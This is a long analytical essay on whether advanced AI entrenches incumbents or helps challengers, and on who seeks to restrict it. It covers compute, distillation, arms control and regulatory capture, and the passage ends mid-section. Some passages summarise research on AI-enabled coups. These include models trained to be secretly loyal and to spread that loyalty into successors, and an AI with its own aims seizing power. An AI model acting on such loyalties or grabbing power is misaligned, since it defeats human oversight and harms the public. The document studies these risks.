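# Does advanced AI strengthen incumbents or challengers, and who tries to restrict it?

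## Incumbents, challengers and what it means for a technology to favour one

Some technologies make powerful states, firms and people more powerful, while others help those who are behind to catch up. Writers on war and politics have long tried to predict which a new invention will do. One of the best-known attempts is George Orwell's essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in the London weekly *Tribune* on 19 October 1945. Orwell complained that the press had said almost nothing about how hard the bomb was to make, which he thought was the most urgent question. His rule of thumb was that power collects in few hands and despots do well when the weapon that decides wars is expensive or difficult to build, and that ordinary people stand a chance when it is cheap and simple. He put tanks, battleships and bombers in the first group, and longbows, muskets, rifles and hand grenades in the second.

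Orwell's main example was the musket. It shot reasonably well and workshops almost anywhere could make it, and he credited these two qualities with the success of the American and French revolutions. The breech-loading rifle was more complicated, but scores of countries could make it and smugglers could move it, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence. Later weapons required heavy industry. Orwell counted five states able to wage war on the grand scale in 1939 and three in 1945. He inferred from President Truman's remarks that only three or four countries could make an atomic bomb, so he expected power to concentrate further.

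Orwell acknowledged that exceptions to the rule could be found, and he supported it with examples, though a historian would want a systematic count. He also wrote that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". A cheap weapon that a rich army can defeat even more cheaply therefore leaves the balance of power about where it was.

The essay is about who gains from a weapon. If people act in their own interest, the strong and the weak will each try to restrict technologies that help the other. This simple hypothesis has some historical support. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, surveyed attempts to limit weapons from antiquity onwards and found that people with political power had repeatedly tried to control weapons that threatened the existing order, such as the crossbow and early firearms. But the legal scholar Sean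 Watts, whose work they draw on, argues that powerful countries rarely succeed at this. The claim about who seeks a limit therefore needs testing separately from the claim that the limit works, since the first could be right and the second wrong. Orwell himself expected an outcome that the hypothesis does not predict. He thought the great powers would most likely agree tacitly never to use the bomb on one another, while keeping it as a threat against everyone unable to retaliate.

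Jay Stanley (2025), an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, applied Orwell's question to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*. In 2022 these models had looked to him like a tank, because only a few giant companies had the money, data and expertise to build one. By August 2025 more developers could build them, smaller versions ran on local machines, and he no longer thought the answer was clear. The blog essay *All Watched Over* (2026) sees the opposite trend, arguing that computers shrank and spread from the 1970s on, whereas AI systems are growing and moving into ever larger data centres.

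Stanley also warned against reading too much into a technology's nature. Soviet dissidents used photocopiers to spread forbidden texts, but manufacturers can make copiers print a hidden mark that links each page to the machine it came from. Design and law can shift a technology away from the side it seemed to favour.

### Three kinds of contest

An incumbent is an actor that already leads a contest when a technology arrives, and a challenger is one that starts behind. Among states, the incumbent is a great power and the challenger may be a weaker state or an armed group fighting a state. Among firms, the incumbent is a dominant company and the challengers are start-ups and smaller rivals. Among individuals, the incumbent is an established expert, or a person rich enough to hire experts, and the challenger is a novice or someone who cannot afford the help. An actor can be both at once. For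 example, Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, is a challenger to OpenAI and an incumbent relative to a new AI start-up in Beijing.

Incumbents and challengers compete for power, which Stead and Hobbs define in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours even when others resist. Power in this sense is relative, so a challenger can become far more capable and still gain no power if the incumbent improves by as much.

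An equalizing technology narrows the gap between incumbents and challengers, and an entrenching technology widens it. Whether the gap narrows can depend on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. Suppose an expert drafts ten contracts a day and a novice drafts two, and an AI tool raises their output to thirteen and four. The ratio falls from 5 to 3.25, but the difference grows from eight contracts to nine. If clients pay by the contract, the expert's lead in income grows. If an employer pays the novice a fifth of the expert's wage, the two used to cost the same per contract, and the novice now costs less.

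The same technology can also equalize one contest and entrench incumbents in another. Suppose a two-person law firm pays a modest monthly fee for an AI service and can now review as many documents as a large firm's whole team of junior lawyers once did. The service equalizes competition among law firms, but the fee goes to one of a few AI developers, which passes much of it on to the owners of the chips. According to the research institute Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Stead and Hobbs describe the extreme case, in which a developer offers its systems to everyone and still captures almost all of the economic gain. There is also a third contest, in which the large firm's junior lawyers may lose their jobs.

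### How developers make frontier AI, and how others get hold of it

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes several stages in making one. In pre-training, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (or parameters, the numbers that determine its output) each time it makes an error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers, which takes less computing power but a lot of labour. Running the finished model adds a growing cost, since many recent models work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from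 scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Computing power, or compute, is the largest hurdle for a newcomer. The compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, but this offsets only part of the growth, and training costs still rise about 3.5-fold annually. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

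A follower may not have to pay all of this. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with under a tenth going to the final runs that produced its released models. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and models that OpenAI never released. A company that already knows which ideas worked could skip much of that exploration. If so, followers should spend a larger share of their compute budgets on final runs. Denain and Wu checked this against two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. MiniMax fitted the prediction, spending 22.6% of its $141 million on final runs, but Z.ai did not, spending 12.3% of its $216 million. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a rough estimate for one family of models,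 and drops to about 12% without it. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right given that it covers only three companies.

A model's developer chooses how others can use it. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and customers send it requests. The developer can watch for misuse, cut off a user, withdraw the model or refuse whole countries, as Anthropic does by not selling access to Claude in China. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish this from full open source, which would include the training data and code. They also point out that a developer can open a closed model later, but nobody can recall weights that people have already copied. Users can also retrain those copies to remove the safeguards.

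Tse and colleagues list the "diffusion of power" beyond a small group of incumbents among the benefits of open weights. Some of them work at Z.ai, which releases such models, so they have an interest in the claim. Open weights spare users the cost of training a model, but Tse and colleagues note that running and adapting the largest ones still takes substantial compute and expertise. The best open models trailed the best closed ones in quality by about four months in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

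Distillation gives followers another way to catch up. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so that the student learns to imitate the teacher. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can do it too, even with a closed model, by sending it many questions and keeping the answers. Some researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Distillation needs a teacher that already exists, so it cannot by itself push the frontier forward, but it can shorten the time a leader stays ahead.

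Whether a rival may do this is disputed. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The attribution rests mostly on Anthropic's own records, with some corroboration from industry partners, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome of the dispute. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusation for Fortune, described it as part of a long-running argument about where normal industry practice becomes fraud.

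### Kinds of restriction, and when one holds

Scharre and Lamberth sort arms control by the stage at which it applies, from access to the underlying technology, through production, to use in war. Their scheme covers agreements between states, but domestic law can also restrict a technology through licences, which matter a good deal for AI.

| Restriction | Example | Who still has the technology |
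|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | The 1925 Geneva Protocol on poison gas | Everyone, though they may not use it |
| Ban on possession | The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel land mines | No state that keeps to the treaty |
| Quantity limit | The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty on warships | Every party, up to a cap |
| Limit on spread | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty; export controls | Those who had it already |
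| Licence | Permits to run a nuclear power station | Whoever meets the conditions |

The last column shows why the simple hypothesis is plausible. Limiting a technology's spread lets incumbents keep what they have and stops challengers from getting it. States that own a technology often limit its spread jointly, through what specialists call a supplier regime. A licence that looks neutral can also favour large firms, because the paperwork and testing may cost a start-up nearly as much as a giant, which can spread the expense over far more customers. Economists call it regulatory capture when firms shape rules to their own advantage in this way.

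A restriction holds when the actors it targets actually restrain themselves or others restrain them, so signing a treaty or passing a law is not enough. Scharre and Lamberth use nearly the same test for success and find that legal form matters little. States used poison gas in the First World War despite a treaty, while the United States and the Soviet Union held back from neutron bombs without a formal agreement. Some restrictions hold only partly, with a few violators, and others last for some years and collapse when the technology or the politics changes.

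The effect of a restriction is the difference between what actors do under it and what they would have done without it. Many of the successes that Scharre and Lamberth describe concern weapons of modest military value. A ban on a weapon that few armies want will hold with little enforcement, so it is easy to give the ban too much credit.

A restriction can also be enforced successfully and still fail to achieve its purpose. American export controls on AI chips are meant to preserve a lead in AI, but distillation could shrink that lead even if no chips reach Chinese developers. Anthropic makes this argument, and adds that distilling at scale takes advanced chips, which it counts as a reason to keep the controls it has long supported. A Chinese company that catches up may therefore have used smuggled chips, relied on distillation, or had good ideas of its own, and its progress alone is not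 enough to tell which.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Historical cases show who asked for a restriction, what they said, and what armies or firms then did, but they are a poor guide to how often people try to restrict disruptive weapons. Scharre and Lamberth note that states usually compete in weapons without any limits, so a list of attempted restrictions leaves out all the disruptive weapons that nobody tried to restrict. A theory that explains every case on the list could still fail on the weapons left out.

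Trials on individuals give much clearer evidence of cause, because researchers give an AI tool to some people at random, withhold it from others, and compare their work. Each result is specific to the task, tool and people tested. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) points out that several studies found AI raised the output of less experienced workers, but those studies tested AI as an aid to a person, and most of the evidence on AI and work predates agents (systems that carry out whole tasks with little human input). Less experienced workers may lose this benefit when AI can do the task without them.

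Measurements of the gaps between developers, firms or countries show where each stood on a given date. Test scores, spending and chip ownership can move in different directions, and none of them is the same as power, meaning the ability to get one's way. The data are also incomplete. Denain and Wu could study MiniMax and Z.ai only because the two companies had to publish accounts before selling shares. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that outsiders know especially little about the systems that developers use only internally, and gaps between public models do not directly measure gaps between internal ones.

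Records from cyberattacks and battlefields cover conflicts between real opponents who adapt as they try to win, so they provide a proper test of Orwell's condition about an "answer". But investigators see only the attacks that somebody detected, and armies and security companies choose what to publish.

Companies' public positions on regulation are easy to collect, but it is also easy to read too much into them. Anthropic supports export controls that hold back its Chinese competitors. Z.ai publishes open-weight models and helped to write a document that praises such models for spreading power. Both positions serve the companies that hold them, but the companies may also believe what they say, so we can't infer their motives from their interests alone. Positions that would cost a company money if governments adopted them are better evidence of motive.

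## Models of when AI capability spreads and when it concentrates

Training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines who gains when AI gets cheaper to make in this way. It combines the causes of the falling cost into one quantity, compute efficiency, which relates the money a developer spends on training to the performance of the finished model. Performance is p = f_a(f_h(i)), where f_h converts an investment of i dollars into computing operations and f_a converts those operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a.

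An improvement in compute efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that the same money buys higher performance for every developer, including the richest. Tucker and colleagues described the same two effects for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), and Pilz and colleagues later applied the idea to compute.

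One illustration compares a large company at the frontier, a mid-sized company, and an individual or small research group. If models gain a useful ability once they pass a certain level of performance, then as efficiency improves, the large company reaches that level first, the mid-sized company later, and the individual or small group last. By then the large company has a better model. The technology is equalizing if it matters only whether someone has the ability, but much less so if it matters who has the best model.

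### How long a follower waits

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance to a third every year, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute would match the leader's present level in ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years. If the follower also doubled its compute every year, its effective compute would grow sixfold annually, and it would reach that level in ln 100 / ln 6, or about 2.6 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite roughly this rate of algorithmic progress for language models in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), but the estimate comes from older models, so the numbers here are only an illustration.

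The leader will keep improving while the follower catches up. The table shows how far ahead the leader is on the day the follower reaches the leader's old level, assuming that both get the same algorithms at the same time.

| Follower's compute, per year | Leader's compute, per year | Wait | Leader's advantage in compute when the wait ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | 4.2 years | 100-fold |
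| Doubles | Constant | 2.6 years | 17-fold |
| Doubles | Grows fivefold | 2.6 years | About 1,050-fold |
| Grows fivefold | Grows fivefold | 1.7 years | 100-fold |

A follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute stays 1.7 years behind indefinitely if its compute grows fivefold a year, as the frontier's does. Faster growth can therefore shorten the lag without narrowing the gap in compute. The best open-weight models lag by four months, much less than any wait in the table, so their developers must have had far more than a hundredth of the leaders' compute or some other way of catching up.

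Distillation is one such way. If it cut the compute needed for a given performance tenfold and budgets stayed constant, the wait would fall from 4.2 years to 2.1. A leader can lengthen the wait again by keeping its best model in-house, where rivals cannot collect its answers.

Pilz and colleagues start from the simplifying assumptions that budgets stay constant, all developers share the same efficiency gains, and developers can use only the models they train themselves. Relaxing the first two mostly helps leaders. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 in 2023, an increase few others could match. It also published GPT-2's design in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4's, so followers had to rediscover its improvements or hire people who knew them. Relaxing the third assumption helps followers, because they can pay to use a leader's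 model, download one whose weights are public, or steal one.

The value of the leader's remaining advantage depends on the task. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute adds almost nothing and followers catch up. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. In stock trading or a lawsuit, someone has to lose, and a slightly better model may take most of the gains. A company can also keep its customers after losing its technical lead, for example by building its AI into office software that is tedious to replace.

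### Large firms first, smaller firms later

Most companies will never train a frontier model. They buy AI, and competition among them depends on which ones buy it and how much they use. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a draft working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, models these decisions mathematically.

Firms in the model differ in productivity, and the more productive ones are larger. Larger firms face customers who are less sensitive to price, so they charge a higher markup over their costs. A firm can produce with ordinary labour alone, or it can pay a fixed cost and then use AI together with workers who have the skills to run it. The fixed cost represents things like retraining staff and reorganising work, and only firms above a certain productivity find it worth paying. Developers make the AI from energy and data.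 Every firm generates data as a by-product of its output and sells it to the developers. New developers enter the market until their profits just cover the cost of entry.

When AI gets cheaper, large firms that already use it use more, cut their costs and take sales from everyone else. Some smaller firms also find the fixed cost worth paying, start using AI and win sales back. When few firms use AI, a price cut leads hardly any new ones to adopt it, so the first effect is stronger and concentration rises (Firooz and colleagues measure it by the share of sales going to the top 10% of firms). Once AI is cheap enough to draw in many smaller firms, concentration falls. Concentration also rises and then falls if the fixed cost drops instead of the price. In that case, the first new adopters are among the top 10%, and smaller firms join later.

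In Firooz and colleagues' model, fitted to American data, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. A Census Bureau survey put adoption at about 18% in the winter of 2025–26, so they predict that concentration will fall as AI spreads further. But 18% is only slightly past the peak, and their calibrated economy, which was meant to match that rate, has 15.2% adoption, almost exactly at the peak. The prediction also depends heavily on what counts as adoption, since two other surveys they mention found rates of about 70% and 78%.

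The historical data fit the hump loosely. Firooz and colleagues used job adverts that ask for AI skills as a sign of adoption. Between 2010 and 2018, industries where such adverts grew faster also became more concentrated. A one-standard-deviation increase went with a rise of about 8 percentage points in the top firm's share of sales. Between 2019 and 2025 the relationship was close to zero. These are correlations across fewer than 90 industries, and the second period includes the pandemic, which disrupted many industries.

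Falling concentration would not necessarily make goods cheaper. If adoption spreads because AI gets cheaper, average markups in the model rise throughout, since AI users keep part of their savings as profit. Firooz and colleagues also let firms improve the AI with their own data, which ought to help large firms because they have more of it. This made concentration higher, but it still rose and then fell as adoption spread. A tax on AI users' revenue, a mild restriction, at first raised concentration, presumably because the smallest adopters gave up AI first.

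The most important assumption here is free entry among AI developers. It excludes the case where a few developers face no new rivals and set prices as they like, so the prediction applies only to competition among firms that buy AI.

### Money, organisation and skills

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that who adopts a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation must change to use it. Money is less of an obstacle when civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. Change is hardest for old institutions that define their main job narrowly and spend little on experiments.

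Nuclear weapons were very expensive but, according to Horowitz, required relatively little reorganisation, so they mainly strengthened states that were already rich. Suicide bombing costs very little, but a group has to change how it recruits and trains members and how it justifies its attacks. Many newer militant groups adopted it, while the Provisional IRA, which had long-established methods, did not. Aircraft carriers required a lot of both money and reorganisation, and few navies ever mastered them.

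Where AI falls in this scheme depends on how an army gets it. An army that rents or downloads a model avoids the cost of training one, so the hard part is changing how officers plan, how units share information and who may give orders to machines. That could favour a small, young force over a large, old one. In a 2018 article, Horowitz argued that military AI would spread quickly if it stayed close to commercial AI, and that early leads would then be hard to keep. The theory rests on few cases, though, and it is hard to tell how ready an army is to reorganise until it fights a war.

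Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity raise productivity only as one industry after another adopts them, often over decades. The country that gains most is therefore the one with many ordinary engineers who can fit the technology into factories and offices. Ding thinks that many accounts get this wrong for general-purpose technologies when they hold that a country rises by dominating the newest industry and collecting the profits before others catch up. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and standardised parts across its industries. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips but did not overtake the United States.

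Ding discussed the argument again in *Who will win the AI race?*, a December 2025 Good Authority podcast interview about American and Chinese rivalry. He thinks the United States is better placed because its AI skills are spread more widely through the economy, while China concentrates on leading industries. His view depends on AI being a general-purpose technology, and he accepts that such forecasts are speculative. If he is right, a follower has years to catch up after someone else's breakthrough. But the theory does not inherently favour followers, because a rich country with many universities and engineers may be best at both invention and adoption.

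### Attack and defence as both sides spend more

In a conflict, the value of an AI system also depends on how well the other side can counter it. Researchers call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance, and often express it as the amount an attacker must spend to overcome a given level of defence spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, pointed out that this ratio can change as both sides spend more. An attacker who needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence will not necessarily need $6 million to overcome $2 million.

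In their simplest example, the search for software flaws, equal growth in spending helps the attacker at first and the defender later. A program contains N flaws. The attacker spends enough to find A of them and the defender enough to find D, each searching at random. The defender fixes the flaws it finds, so the expected number left for the attacker to use is A × (N − D)/N. If the program has ten flaws, the attacker expects 0.9 usable flaws when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 again when each finds nine, and zero when each finds all ten.

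They found the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion. The defender does not know where the attack will come and spreads troops along the whole border, while the attacker masses troops at a few points. Adding soldiers to both sides at first makes breakthroughs bigger. But only so many troops can usefully fight in one place, so with enough soldiers the defender can fill the entire front.

The pattern appears when the defender can eventually cover every point of attack, and when a fully covered point is safe. Missile defence probably doesn't meet both conditions. Suppose each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its missile, and every missile that gets through hits its target. Ten missiles against ten interceptors then give one hit on average, and a hundred against a hundred give ten. Launching a solid wall of interceptors would not solve this, because they would get in one another's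 way. Garfinkel and Dafoe are unsure about drone swarms. Defensive drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, so filling the air around a ship with them is at least conceivable.

AI tools that find software flaws let both attackers and defenders search more at low cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this to help attackers for a while and defenders in the long run, if defenders can find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. Defenders could benefit sooner if both sides use similar tools, because they will then tend to find the same flaws, and a flaw that the defender has also found is useless to the attacker.

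All of this assumes that the defender spends money too. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which concerns organisations with outdated security, points out that an attacker who spends something has the advantage over a defender who spends nothing. AI can therefore favour defence at a large bank and attack at a small hospital in the same year. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean several things, including the incentive to attack, the damage done and the difficulty of an attack. It considers continuing to push the balance towards defence more useful than working out which side AI favours. Defence may be harder in biology than in software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that biological attack is already easier than defence and that AI may widen the difference.

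An advantage for attackers does not necessarily help challengers, since great powers also attack and weak states also defend. It does help small groups in one respect, because they need to find only one of the many gaps in a large state's or company's defenses.

### Rulers who need fewer people

The engineers in Ding's model and the officers in Horowitz's can also refuse to cooperate, and rulers and owners have to take that into account. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, considers what would happen if they no longer had to. The report was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Even a dictator needs soldiers to obey, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going, and each of these groups has some power because it can refuse. An AI system that could do their jobs would remove this check on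 the ruler's power.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. Someone inside a developer could train a model to be secretly loyal to one person, and have it build the same loyalty into later models it helps make. Or a few people could keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them for weapons design, hacking and political strategy. They note that past coups have sometimes succeeded with a few battalions, when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system, if such systems become as efficient as the brain. All three routes require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and the first two also require governments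 or armies to deploy it in important roles.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add economic reasons to expect concentration. If AI does most of the work, income goes mainly to the owners of capital and land, who are already few, and others can no longer catch up by working hard. Faster growth also makes a small head start matter more. In their toy example, the size of an economy follows e^(t²), so growth keeps speeding up, and one country stays a year ahead of another on the same curve. The leader's economy is about 20 times the size of the follower's when the follower is at year one, and about 150 times the size at year two. A leader could use its head start to buy up scarce minerals, file patents or shape regulation in its own favour.

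One reply is that AI is a poor tool for controlling people. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) points out that threats to a regime are rare, so any system that searches for them will mostly accuse innocent people. Suppose one citizen in ten thousand is a threat and the system is 99% accurate. In a city of a million, it would find 99 of the 100 threats and wrongly flag about 10,000 other people. If officials checked every alert, the system would lose much of the speed that made AI attractive. Citizens also change their behaviour to avoid detection, and local officials adjust the data to please their superiors. In 2022, officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly turned the health codes on bank depositors' phones red to keep them from travelling to a protest, which damaged trust in the whole health code system.

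This argument is strong on surveillance but weaker on coups. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that Iran's cameras failed to stop the uprising of January 2026 and that the regime survived by killing protesters on a massive scale. Those killings required thousands of people who were willing to shoot, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that rulers might one day not need such people. A ruler whose machines would fire on any crowd when ordered could suppress an uprising without predicting who is disloyal.

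A commenter on the forum LessWrong raised a different objection under the post *AI-enabled coups*. A plotter who relies on AI instead of people has to trust the AI and has few people left to keep it in check, so a system with its own aims could take power for itself. This would make a human seizure of power less likely to last, but it would do little to help everyone else.

### Where the models disagree

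Pilz and colleagues expect the leader to stay ahead as AI gets cheaper, while Firooz and colleagues expect large firms' lead to shrink once enough smaller firms adopt AI. Both can be right, because the first prediction is about AI developers and the second is about their customers. They conflict if the best models are much better than the cheap ones and only large firms can afford to use the best ones heavily. Firooz and colleagues' model excludes this case because every adopter buys the same AI. In that case, large firms could keep gaining for much longer, especially in fields like trading, where a small advantage wins most of the money.

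Ding and Horowitz disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse about what slows AI adoption. If people have to rebuild factories, offices and armies around AI, adoption takes years, and a lead of a few months in model quality matters little. If AI systems can do most of that rebuilding themselves, skilled engineers matter less and the advantage goes to whoever owns the most chips. Evidence that companies get large gains from AI agents without retraining staff or changing how they work would count against Ding's view.

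The offence-defence balance matters most when followers have nearly caught up. If models approach a performance ceiling, incumbents can no longer defend themselves by having better AI. They may still be safe from software attacks once they have found nearly all the flaws in their own software. With missiles, and perhaps biological weapons, near-equality in AI helps attackers.

The models also lead to opposite advice about whether spreading AI is safe. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to share their strongest systems with several independent parties, so that no small group has exclusive access. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about Anthropic's Mythos model, argues that once many people have models with similar hacking skills, a smaller group can disrupt a country's digital infrastructure at a critical moment. Which risk is greater depends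 on how many people it still takes to seize power and whether defenders get the same models early enough to fix their systems.

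## Theories of who asks for limits and when limits hold

Whichever side a technology favours, those who stand to lose from it have a reason to want it restricted. Lawyers, political scientists and economists have developed this idea in studying armies, industries and ruling elites, but they disagree about how often the losers succeed.

### States guarding a position

Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, reviewed states' attempts to limit weapons through the law of war, from poison to cluster munitions. He concluded that six traits of a weapon affect whether states accept a limit on it.

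| Trait | How it affects limits, according to Watts |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness | States rarely give up a weapon that reaches targets nothing else can reach, or that wins wars |
| Novelty | Mixed: states accepted early limits on gas but not on submarines |
| Deployment | Armies that already use a weapon widely resist a ban, though they may accept rules on its use |
| Medical compatibility | States more readily limit weapons whose wounds field hospitals cannot treat |
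| Disruptiveness | Powerful states often seek limits on weapons that threaten their position, and seldom succeed |
| Notoriety | Public campaigns can make even a common and useful weapon open to limits |

Watts thinks a weapon's effectiveness probably matters most to whether limits on it hold, but its disruptiveness bears most directly on incumbents and challengers. He argues that states that owe their power to existing weapons have "quite naturally" tried to keep disruptive ones from others, and that this motive seems to have driven as many campaigns for limits as humanitarian concern has. The medieval church's ban on the crossbow would have protected mounted nobles, and the submarine ban Britain sought would have protected its navy. Both efforts failed, and Watts finds few if any successful limits on disruptive weapons.

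Poison is an awkward case for Watts's theory, because it has killed many rulers, yet states have mostly kept to the ban on it. He replies that poison disrupts politics more than battles. That may be right, but it narrows the theory to fit an exception.

Watts also focuses on the law of war, which mainly governs what weapons armies may use, not who may have them. He counts nuclear weapons as the most resistant to regulation because the states that have them accept no specific rule against using them. Yet only ten states have ever acquired them. Powerful states can limit a weapon's spread even if they fail to ban it or never try, and this is the restriction that suits them best.

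Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) offers a theory of how the superpowers limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Its game-theoretic model combines two views of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. One is that the treaty is a grand bargain, in which states give up the bomb because others do too. The other is that it is a cartel run by the states that already have the bomb. In the model, most states comply willingly because they prefer this to a world full of nuclear powers, but a few want the bomb regardless. The United States and the Soviet Union could coerce these states only because there were so few of them. The superpowers also had to act together, both to share the burden and to keep either from exploiting the other's restraint.

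On this account, the superpowers became willing to accept the burdens of enforcement after France and China built bombs and turned into more difficult allies. The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes this in *Article Review Forum 68*, a set of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017). He argues that the Soviet Union worried mainly about West Germany, and that the United States changed course because Soviet missiles could now reach it. Either way, incumbents were restricting a technology that would have made weaker states harder to coerce.

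In the 1950s both superpowers gave up secrecy and shared nuclear technology with allies such as France and China, according to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), which summarises research by Jeffrey Colgan and Nicholas Miller. Soon afterwards the superpowers jointly set up the International Atomic Energy Agency to put safeguards on such help. An incumbent competing with another incumbent may want to strengthen its own followers, so a theory about incumbents has to distinguish competition between incumbents from competition with challengers.

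Some campaigns for limits come from people who are not in any military contest. Human Rights Watch's *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2017) credits civil society with driving the bans on blinding lasers, anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch took part in these campaigns, so it has an interest in claiming credit, but Watts also thinks organised campaigning turned opinion against landmines and cluster munitions. He adds that the United States, Russia and China, which had invested heavily in both weapons, were especially resistant to banning them.

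### Firms that gain from rules

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Governments can subsidise an industry, keep out newcomers, hold back substitutes or fix prices. A few firms that each gain a lot will lobby for such help, while millions of customers who each lose a little have no reason to spend time opposing it. Stigler noted that the American airline regulator had not admitted any new trunk airline since it was created in 1938.

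He also tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and also where railways mostly carried goods over long distances, on which trucks were a weaker threat. States with better roads also set higher limits, as one would expect if regulators cared only about the roads, so private interests explain only part of the pattern.

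Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a firm might welcome a rule that costs it money. Suppose small firms make a product for $10 a unit and competition keeps the price there, while one large firm makes it for $8 and sells a million units a year, for a profit of $2 million. A new rule costs every firm $100,000 a year. A small firm selling 100,000 units has to charge $11 to cover this, so the price rises by a dollar. The large firm's cost per unit rises by only about ten cents. If its sales fall by a tenth, its profit is still $2.6 million. It gains from the rule unless it loses more than 30% of its sales.

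The rule helps the large firm only because it raises the price by more than the firm's cost per unit. If small firms can ignore the rule, or if it applies only to products above a certain size, only the large firm pays to comply. The prediction therefore depends on the details of the rule, and a leading firm may well support one licensing scheme and oppose another.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described alliances between groups that support the same law for different reasons. Baptists support laws that close liquor shops on Sundays because they think Sunday drinking is wrong. Bootleggers support them because their legal competitors have to close. The Baptists supply a moral argument that politicians can repeat in public, and the bootleggers can profit without arguing for the laws publicly. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler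 described such an alliance between environmentalists and eastern American coal producers. Both backed a policy that made new power stations install equipment to clean their smoke, which removed much of the advantage of cleaner coal from the West.

Yandle's theory predicts which coalitions will form and which version of a rule is likely to win, but not whether the rule is a good idea. The bootlegger's profit is not evidence for or against the Baptist's view of drinking, and a firm that would gain from a safety rule may be asking for one that is needed anyway.

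### Rulers who fear losing office

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006) why some rulers do not welcome inventions that would make their country richer and give them more to tax. New technology brings upheaval, which can erode the advantages of already being in power, and rulers who are overthrown can no longer collect taxes.

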